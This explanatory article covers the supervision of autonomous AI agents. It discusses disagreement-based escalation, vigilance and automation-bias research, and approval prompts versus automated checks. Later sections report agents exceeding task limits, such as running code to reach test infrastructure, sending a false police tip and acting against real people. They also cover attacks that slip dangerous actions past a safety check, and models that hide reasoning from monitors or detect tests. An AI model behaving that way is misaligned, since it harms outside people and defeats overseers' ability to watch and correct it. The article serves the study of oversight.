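# Monitoring autonomous AI systems and escalating disagreements to human operators

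## What is disagreement-based escalation?

Disagreement-based escalation is a way to supervise an autonomous machine or program. A second source of judgement works on the same case, and a person has to decide only when the two differ by more than a set amount. The method suits systems that are usually right and that work too fast, or for too long, for anyone to check every step.

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple example in a car. The first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, keeps a car in its lane by continually choosing a steering angle. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples, which computed its own steering angle from dashboard camera video. Other software compared the two angles. When they differed enough over the course of a second, a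 screen warned the driver, who could take the wheel or let Autopilot carry on. The comparison didn't require knowing how Autopilot works internally.

In this set-up, Autopilot is the primary system, the one whose decisions are being checked. The neural network supplies the second signal, which in other settings can come from another AI model, a fixed rule or a person's reading of the same case. The threshold is the amount of disagreement (or, in some systems, doubt) at which a case goes to the operator, the person responsible for watching the system and stepping in. Escalation means passing a case to the operator for a decision, and the handover is the moment when the operator takes over the decision or the control. In a car, the handover can come after the escalation, because Autopilot keeps steering until the driver responds to the warning.

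An autonomous system is generally a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly stricter definition that requires long sequences of actions in complex environments. Much of the current interest is in AI agents, which easily meet that definition. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. A coding agent, for instance, may read files, change them, run commands and react to the results for hours at a time. Its operator is often just its user, who wants the task done and has to supervise the agent at the same time. This double role is central to the criticism of current practice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi,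 2026).

### Where the person stands

The usual phrase for human involvement, "human in the loop", is too loose to be much help. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several separate traditions. In aviation the human in the loop prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises an attack, and in machine learning the human provides feedback from which a model learns. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists more positions, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards, and adds that people in each position have different information. For example, a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out.

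For monitoring, the distinction that matters is how a case comes to a person's attention, and there are three main arrangements.

One approach is to have a person approve each action. Before acting, the system stops and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow that one action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. In the simpler version, the user confirms the proposed action. In the other, control returns to the operator, who can change the details or add missing context before anything runs. Gipiškis and colleagues reserve "human-in-the-loop" for roughly this kind of supervision, where a human influences most or all of the system's decisions for as long as it operates. A system that must wait for approval at every step is hardly autonomous, and it can go no faster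 than the person reading the prompts.

Another approach is for a person to watch and intervene when something looks wrong. Gipiškis and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the system keeps working without intervention while a human supervises it. Examples include an Autopilot driver without the extra neural network and the "observer" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which classifies agents by the user's role. The observer can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Prompts don't interrupt the work, but the person has to notice errors without help.

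The remaining arrangement is to call a person only for selected cases. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who made factory management a discipline, recommended a version of this in 1911. An assistant would go through all the reports first and mark the especially good and especially bad results, so that the manager could review the state of the work in a few minutes. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces this "management by exception" from Taylor to the control of automated machinery in the 1970s, and then to plans for air traffic control in which aircraft would mostly choose their own routes and controllers would handle the exceptions.

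Developers of AI agents are now moving the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's response to a US government consultation, in which the company argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now replaces most approval prompts in new sessions on several plans. The check allows routine actions and blocks those that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. The approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This closely resembles disagreement-based escalation, since one program in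 effect disputes what another proposes, but many of the disputes never reach a person.

### What sets disagreement apart from other triggers

When a person reviews only some cases, the system needs a way to select them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the common triggers for agents as actions that involve sensitive data, irreversible operations, and confidence below a threshold. The first two select cases by how much damage a mistake would do, regardless of how likely a mistake is. A confidence trigger does reflect the likelihood of a mistake, but if the confidence figure comes from the primary system, the trigger shares that system's blind spots and does not fire when the system is confidently wrong.

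Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied human control of machines, described a scale of automation with ten levels, from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores its human supervisor. At the ninth level, the machine acts first and informs the human afterwards if it "decides to". Disagreement-based escalation takes that choice away from the primary system and bases it on a comparison with something outside that system.

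Disagreement-based escalation is also aimed more at whether a system is coping than at whether conditions are unusual. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from what people expect of a process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the process is not coping or soon won't be. Heavy traffic in a sector of airspace is an anomaly, but if the pilots are sorting it out among themselves, there is no exception and the controller doesn't need to step in. A trigger based on traffic density can't tell these situations apart. Comparing Autopilot's steering angle with a neural network's comes closer to detecting exceptions, because it checks how the primary system is handling the road against an alternative. However, the angles might also diverge because the neural network is handling a bend badly while Autopilot is handling it well.

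As with any trigger, disagreement gives the operator control only if the comparison happens before the action, or while somebody can still undo it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls consulting the user after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

Disagreement-based escalation does not depend on AI. In double reading, two doctors examine the same medical image separately, and a further opinion can settle cases where they disagree. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* describes an example from aviation, in which a message appears on both pilots' displays when the left and right airspeed readings differ by more than 5 knots for at least 5 seconds. On one night take-off examined by BEA, the French accident investigation authority, the crew saw the message, checked the standby instrument and found that the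 right-hand display was the faulty one.

### The four possible outcomes

In each case, the primary system is either right or wrong, and the second signal either agrees or disagrees with it. They count as agreeing when the difference between them is below the threshold, since two steering angles will almost never match exactly. The table uses invented numbers to show how 1,000 cases might divide among the four combinations.

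| | Second signal agrees (no escalation) | Second signal disputes (case goes to operator) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary system right | 880: right and agreed | 70: false alarm | 950 |
| Primary system wrong | 20: shared error | 30: caught | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A false alarm takes some of the operator's time and, if there are many, tries their patience. A shared error, which some papers call a false agreement, is worse because the system continues without alerting anyone. An error is "caught" when the case reaches a person, who may still get it wrong. This can happen even when the second signal is also wrong. If the correct steering angle is zero, but Autopilot steers left and the neural network steers right, the driver still gets a warning because the two disagree.

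Three measures come out of the table:

- The base rate is how often errors occur among all cases: 50 / 1,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of escalated cases in which the primary system was wrong: 30 / 100, or 30%.
- Recall is the share of the primary system's errors that reach the operator: 30 / 50, or 60%.

At a precision of 30%, seven in ten warnings are false alarms, but disagreement still finds more errors than random checking for the same amount of work. With a base rate of 5%, an operator who reviews 100 cases picked at random would expect to find 5 errors, while reviewing the 100 cases flagged by disagreement finds 30. If the operator corrects all 30 and introduces no errors into the other 70, the total number of errors falls from 50 to 20, which is 2% of all cases.

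However, precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors. Suppose the primary system improves and makes only 5 errors in 1,000 cases, while the second signal still disputes 60% of the errors and about 7% of the correct decisions. The second signal then catches 3 errors and raises about 73 false alarms, so its precision drops to roughly 4%. This is a drawback for disagreement-based escalation, which is most naturally used with systems that are nearly always right. The FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, includes a rule based on the same arithmetic: designers should inform users that false alarms are inevitable, particularly when base rates are low.

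Moving the threshold shifts cases from one column of the table to the other. With a lower threshold, the second signal might disagree with 40 of the 50 errors instead of 30, and with 210 correct decisions instead of 70. Recall would rise to 80%, precision would fall to 16%, and the operator would have 250 cases to deal with. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. No threshold would catch an error on which the two signals match exactly.

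In real use, the operator at first sees only the table's totals, 900 cases without a dispute and 100 with one. Reviewing the 100 disputed cases is already part of the job, and it shows that 70 were false alarms and 30 were errors, so the operator learns the system's precision with almost no extra work. Learning its recall is harder. To discover the 20 errors among the 900 agreed cases, someone has to check a sample of those cases independently or wait for the consequences to show up. A team can therefore run such a system for a long time with a good idea of how many alarms are false but very little idea of how many errors it misses.

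### Two open questions

A second signal is worth adding only if an attentive operator following the system's work would miss some of the 50 errors. Operators might miss them partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, and partly because an agent produces so much output. Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer in place does not make the oversight reliable. Automation bias may also affect the escalated cases, since a person who tends to side with the machine may do so even with a warning on the screen.

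The other question is whether disagreement picks the right cases for that person. That depends on how many of the 50 errors the second signal disputes. Here it disputes 30 and shares the other 20. A high rate of agreement is not evidence that the second signal catches errors well. If it merely copied the primary system, it would agree on all 1,000 cases and never raise a false alarm, but all 50 errors would go through.

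## Why do people miss errors in systems that are usually right?

Experiments going back to the 1940s show that people overlook rare faults and signals even when they are well trained and trying hard.

### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, British airmen looked for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, they missed more and more blips as a flight went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

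Mackworth's Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reduced the job to its dullest elements. A pointer like a clock hand moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one a second. It jumped two steps at once 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements, and participants had to report each jump. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

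People missed more jumps after the first half hour, and they did not recover without a break. Shalev calls the fall in detection drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a fall of about 10% after 30 minutes, then a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, and at least half of the eventual decline occurred in the first 15 minutes.

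The half-hour break restored performance completely, and a telephone call in the middle of the watch did so temporarily. The caller urged the participant to try harder, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, attribute the recovery to the interruption. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but that feedback on how they were doing helped.

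Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. A person who reports fewer jumps may have become worse at telling a jump from an ordinary step, or may see the jumps just as well and have become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false reports, the ordinary steps that the person reports as jumps. Its measure of sensitivity is

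d′ = z(share of real signals reported) − z(share of ordinary events reported),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose someone starts by reporting 80% of the jumps and 5% of the ordinary steps, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later the same person reports only 60% of the jumps. If false reports have dropped to 1.3%, d′ is still about 2.5 and the person has only become more cautious. If false reports are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to 1.9 and the person really is seeing less.

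Two papers published in 1963 came to opposite conclusions on this. Klein and Feltmate, who trace the dispute from there, add that someone who looks away or daydreams for part of the watch makes fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms, which in the totals looks like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. Some of the newer studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review point to growing caution and lapses of attention as the dependable causes. Growing caution may even be reasonable, because *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that people gradually learn how rare the signals are and adjust.

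The Clock Test is a poor model of some monitoring jobs. In experiments where people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed a fair number of signals throughout. However, people do worse when routine events come faster, even if the share of real signals stays the same. Operators face this condition when an agent produces a rapid stream of ordinary actions.

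### Looking for something rare

Rarity also causes misses by itself, even in a short task. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and say whether it was there. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* repeats these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms. Some misses may be slips, since a person who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row can press it again before taking in the image.

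These numbers are less discouraging than they look for anyone supervising a system that keeps improving, because people miss fewer errors in total when the system makes fewer of them. In a set of 1,000 images, people would miss 35 of 500 targets if targets appeared in 50% of the images, and 3 of 10 if they appeared in 1%. But the number missed falls only about twelve-fold while the number of targets falls fifty-fold, because people are more likely to miss each remaining target.

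People seem to miss a target more often when that kind of target is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Thirty of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Either way, the result is a concern for operators, because the mistakes that a good system still makes are often of kinds they have hardly ever seen.

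Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several unsuccessful ones: showing searchers the parts of the image they had not yet looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before answering. Having two people search the same image reduced the effect in some experiments but not in others. Even trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect.

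Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 displays. In another block, they saw 50 extra displays, some or all of which contained a T, and learned after each extra display where the T had been. They then found more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false reports. Airports already use a similar method, with software that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag.

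However, when the students had to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly Ts helped them mainly with Ts. They had become better at picking out things that looked like the planted target, but eye tracking showed that they didn't examine more of the display. A company that plants known errors in an agent's output to keep reviewers alert should therefore expect them to get better at finding errors of that kind, but to improve much less at finding unfamiliar ones.

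Operators who review only the cases where systems disagree encounter errors far more often than those who review everything, so errors seem less rare to them. This benefit of disagreement-based escalation is separate from the time it saves, but it shrinks as the primary system improves.

One of the experiments that Becker and colleagues review suggests that picking out suspicious cases isn't enough. When researchers asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, the rarity effect vanished, because every display required a choice. When other researchers added a second step, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned at that step. An operator who receives an escalated case has to answer much the same question, and may well get into the habit of answering no if most escalations are false alarms.

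### Growing used to reliable automation

In the search experiments, people did the whole job themselves. When a machine does the job and a person only has to notice its failures, the machine's track record affects how closely the person looks.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes. Each person did four 30-minute sessions.

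After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures if its performance was constant than if it varied. Constant performance seems to have given them little reason to keep checking. When watching the systems was their only task, the effect disappeared, and people caught the failures very efficiently in both cases.

Complacency here looks like a choice about where to direct limited attention. People had steering and fuel to look after, so they gave less attention to the part that seemed to be under control. Someone who answers email while a coding agent runs is in the same situation. One remedy would be to stop answering email, but the benefit might not last, since the performance of Mackworth's participants declined even though they mostly had nothing else to do.

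People can miss errors because they don't look, but automation bias can also lead people who do look to defer to the machine. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases the person appears to have approved the error. An alarm may be enough for someone who wasn't looking, but someone who defers to the machine needs a reason to doubt it.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that these weaknesses make the usual job description for a human monitor incoherent. Most of her examples come from industrial plants, where automatic controllers ran routine operations and people stayed on to watch them and take over in abnormal conditions.

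The argument starts from Mackworth's finding that nobody can concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People therefore cannot watch for unlikely faults, and an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The operator won't, because an alarm system that has worked well for a long time is also a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes require operators to log readings to keep them attentive, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

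Bainbridge then argues that judging the controller's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, taking more factors into account and working more precisely and quickly. The operator can't repeat its calculations in time to check them, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, there is no obvious reason to prefer the operator's judgement when the two differ.

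The first part of the argument overstates Mackworth's result. Performance in the Clock Test declined, but people kept detecting jumps for two hours, and a monitor who catches some faults may still be worth having. The question about the alarm, however, applies directly to disagreement-based escalation, because the operator has nothing to notice when the second signal stops registering disagreements.

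The argument about judgement is strongest when checking a decision takes as much skill as making it, as with a controller that balances dozens of variables. Other decisions are much easier to check than to make. A programmer can test an agent's code even if they could not have written it, and nobody has to be a better programmer than the agent to see that a command will delete a database.

Bainbridge also argued that monitoring weakens the skills it requires. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. Such skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched for some years may have become a novice again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people use it less often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the first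 automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

This affects checking as well as taking over control, because a person who no longer knows how a process should behave will not recognise when it is behaving wrongly. Bainbridge's evidence is indirect, because the studies behind the plant example compared novices with experts and did not follow the same people before and after automation. She suggests having operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

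### Approving an agent's commands

Most of this evidence comes from radar, letters on a screen and flight simulators. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large experiment on AI agents as part of its case for replacing most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences because only the displayed text had changed.

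The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
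| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table suggests that people may not catch much of what the software misses. The check let through 116 commands, and the testers stopped 6 of them, which raises the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

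Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with the length of the session. The decline resembles the one Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

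The result is consistent with automation bias, because the evidence against the command was in the prompt that the tester approved. It doesn't show whether testers read the command and trusted the agent, read it without understanding it, or never read it. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, and a chart caption reproduced on *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026) calls them developers. If most of them could recognise a destructive command, Bainbridge's point about machines outclassing their monitors explains little of the failure, and inattention or habit explains more.

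There is good reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary users. The testers were paid to get through a session and had none of their own code at risk. A developer working on a company's live database has more to lose and would probably take more care. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The comparison with the automated check has a different weakness, because Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. The experiment therefore measures the check's recall but not its precision, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Gusto, a company that uses the check, found at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests that the check does not block everything but doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistaken.

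Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks to get dangerous actions past the check. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Willison accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the main experiment. Willison also wants more independent confirmation that it can stop prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

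### What users do in practice

Anthropic's records of real use show that users review little before answering approval prompts. Users approve 97% of the prompts, but most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reader would also have a high approval rate. The stronger evidence is that many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were so broad that they would allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

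The same users behave differently when the agent shows them a plan before starting work. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This seems to be the most useful finding in the article for anyone designing a system that consults people only occasionally. Users see a plan only once or a few times per task, it is written in ordinary language, and it concerns what they want, which they know better than the agent does. The comparison is imperfect because users may reject a perfectly safe plan just to change a detail, and plans probably need changing more often than single commands do. But users who reject this many plans are plainly reading them, which suggests that people will scrutinise questions if there are few of them and the answers make a difference.

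Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

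This evidence is closer to real work than the experiment but weaker as a comparison. Users chose between manual approval and the automated check rather than being randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution or type of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the automated check more readily for minor reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the check prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be due to chance.

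Anthropic also sells the product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping for permission. That is a reason for others to repeat the work, especially the comparison of real sessions. But this interest does not easily explain a gap as wide as 13.6% against 89%, and the low human figure fits what psychologists with no commercial stake had found over decades. Even if ordinary developers caught three times as large a share of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems, which is sound only if they review those more carefully than routine prompts.

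### What human variability contributes

All of these experiments treat people as detectors and score them against answers the experimenter already has. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to the thinking behind such comparisons. They accept Bainbridge's argument about automation and extend it to training, procedures and design, which they say engineers use to make people behave more like reliable machine parts. They consider the variability that engineers try to remove an "indispensable asset", because no designer can foresee everything that will happen at work and people constantly fill the gaps.

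In one study of operating theatres, anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Its standard display didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before every operation they went through an elaborate routine of connecting cables, assigning channels and rearranging windows until it showed what they needed. They came to call this the "normal" screen. Anyone counting departures from the intended set-up would have recorded all of this as human error, although it made the equipment usable.

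Hollnagel and Dekker offer a theoretical argument with cases but no new experiment, and nothing in it suggests that people spot rare faults better than Mackworth or Wolfe found. Their argument does show a limit of tests like Anthropic's. Somebody decided in advance which commands were dangerous, so a person could get no credit for noticing a problem that nobody had thought to include. The 39% of plans that users reject may be closer to the contribution Hollnagel and Dekker have in mind, since an automated check can detect a destructive command but still miss that the user wanted different work done.

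## What makes AI agents harder to watch than earlier machines?

For most of the history of automation, the people watching a machine could in principle work out what it would do next. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace how this changed. The industrial robots of the mid-twentieth century ran sequences that engineers had written in advance, and people could change the code or physically intervene. From the 1980s, systems such as adaptive cruise control made small decisions from radar data, but within rules that people understood. Systems that learn from data have no such rules for people to consult, and they often act faster than a person can react. AI agents are such systems, and they also do much longer jobs.

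### More work than anyone can read

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a pace that would multiply them by ten in a year.

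The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need, and an agent that finishes sooner leaves its operator even less time to follow along. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps, and each produces 200 words of reasoning, commands and results. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 14 hours to read all 200,000 words. Code takes longer to read than prose, and at half that speed the reading would take 28 hours, about as long as doing the task by hand. This estimate is rough and depends heavily on the assumptions. With only 200 steps, reading at full speed would take less than 3 hours. But one person may run several agents, and five of them would produce five times as much to read.

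Time horizon estimates are uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the leading model of March 2026 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need to do them. It has since added longer tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than a benchmark. At an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is mainly criticising extrapolations from METR's results, so the 27-hour figure is still usable as a measurement of those tasks. But a typical working session is probably much shorter, and the reading problem would then come more from the number of sessions than from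 their length.

A 50% success rate also means that an operator who assigns tasks at the limit of a model's ability should expect half of them to fail. Errors are rare only on shorter tasks, so people are most likely to stop looking for them there.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reading only an agent's finished product does not reliably reveal its errors, although it would save most of the reviewing time. An agent may call a tool with the wrong settings, misreport what the tool returned, or invent a tool that doesn't exist, and later steps build on the mistake. When several agents share a job, one may fail to pass on something another needs. The evidence of these errors is somewhere in the plans, tool calls and messages between agents, but some of these records change or disappear as the work goes on.

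### When the machine is the better judge

Even an operator with time to read everything may be worse at the task than the system is. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

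Suppose a physician can override the system and always substitutes their own diagnosis when the two differ. Accuracy on the very hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%, a net loss of 47 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. If the physician's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, the physician would correct about 6 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases and replace about 53 right ones with wrong ones. If the two tended to fail on the same cases, both numbers would be smaller, but the difference would still be 47.

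The veto improves accuracy only if the physician can identify cases in which the system is more likely than they are to be wrong. It would also help if a mistaken veto did less harm. A physician who responds to a doubtful diagnosis by ordering another test loses some time and money if the system was right, but doesn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

This complicates the usual idea of human control. Liu and Xu want a system to accept a physician's correction and act on it, and they want people to make the final decision in high-risk work. They also think control requires people to understand how the system reaches its decisions. The Microsoft figures suggest that people who override a system without that understanding could do more harm than good. Liu and Xu also want people to make the final decision because a person should answer for what the system does, and that reason doesn't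 depend on accuracy.

The study probably overstates the gap between the system and the person who would be able to overrule it in a hospital. The Korean news report 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

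People are also still better than models at some kinds of work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An operator may therefore be a good judge of whether an agent's work is worthwhile, even when they can't judge whether it is done correctly.

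### Harm that looks like ordinary work

A broken pump usually stops or shows an odd gauge reading, but an agent can go wrong while appearing to work sensibly, because users want agents to persist and find workarounds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that it had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

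Trying another route after a failure is normal problem-solving. The agent's mistake was to go outside the limits of the task, and an operator could recognise this only by knowing those limits and noticing the step that crossed them. A check that looks at one step at a time has the same difficulty.

Some actions also do harm before anyone can review them. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents acted on real outside systems. In one, an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department. A later correction can't undo anything the police have already done. Similarly, taking down private data that an agent has made public can't undo the exposure.

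During an AISI cybersecurity test, agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and made several changes before resuming most of its work. The changes included monitoring tests while they run and restricting the agents' internet access, which limits the harm an agent can do even if the monitor misses something.

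### Reading the agent's reasoning

In one respect, agents are easier to watch than many other learned systems, because they usually write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, before they act. An agent might delete a folder to clear out temporary files or to hide a failed test. The command is the same in both cases, but the reasoning may reveal the purpose, possibly in time for someone to stop the deletion.

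Reading an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is useful because models do better on hard problems when they write down intermediate steps and build on them. Much of the thinking therefore takes place where a monitor, usually another AI model that reviews the agent's work, can read it. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, recommends monitoring the chain of thought but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

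In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how oversight of AI systems might break down. It drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight methods as largely effective on current systems, but identifies more than twenty ways in which they could get worse. The most serious would be a shift to models that reason entirely in their internal state, with no text to read. The experts disagreed about whether such models will become dominant.

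By December, AISI had measurements showing that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A Chinese news report, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model AISI had tested before, the figure was about 6 minutes.

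Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in real use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

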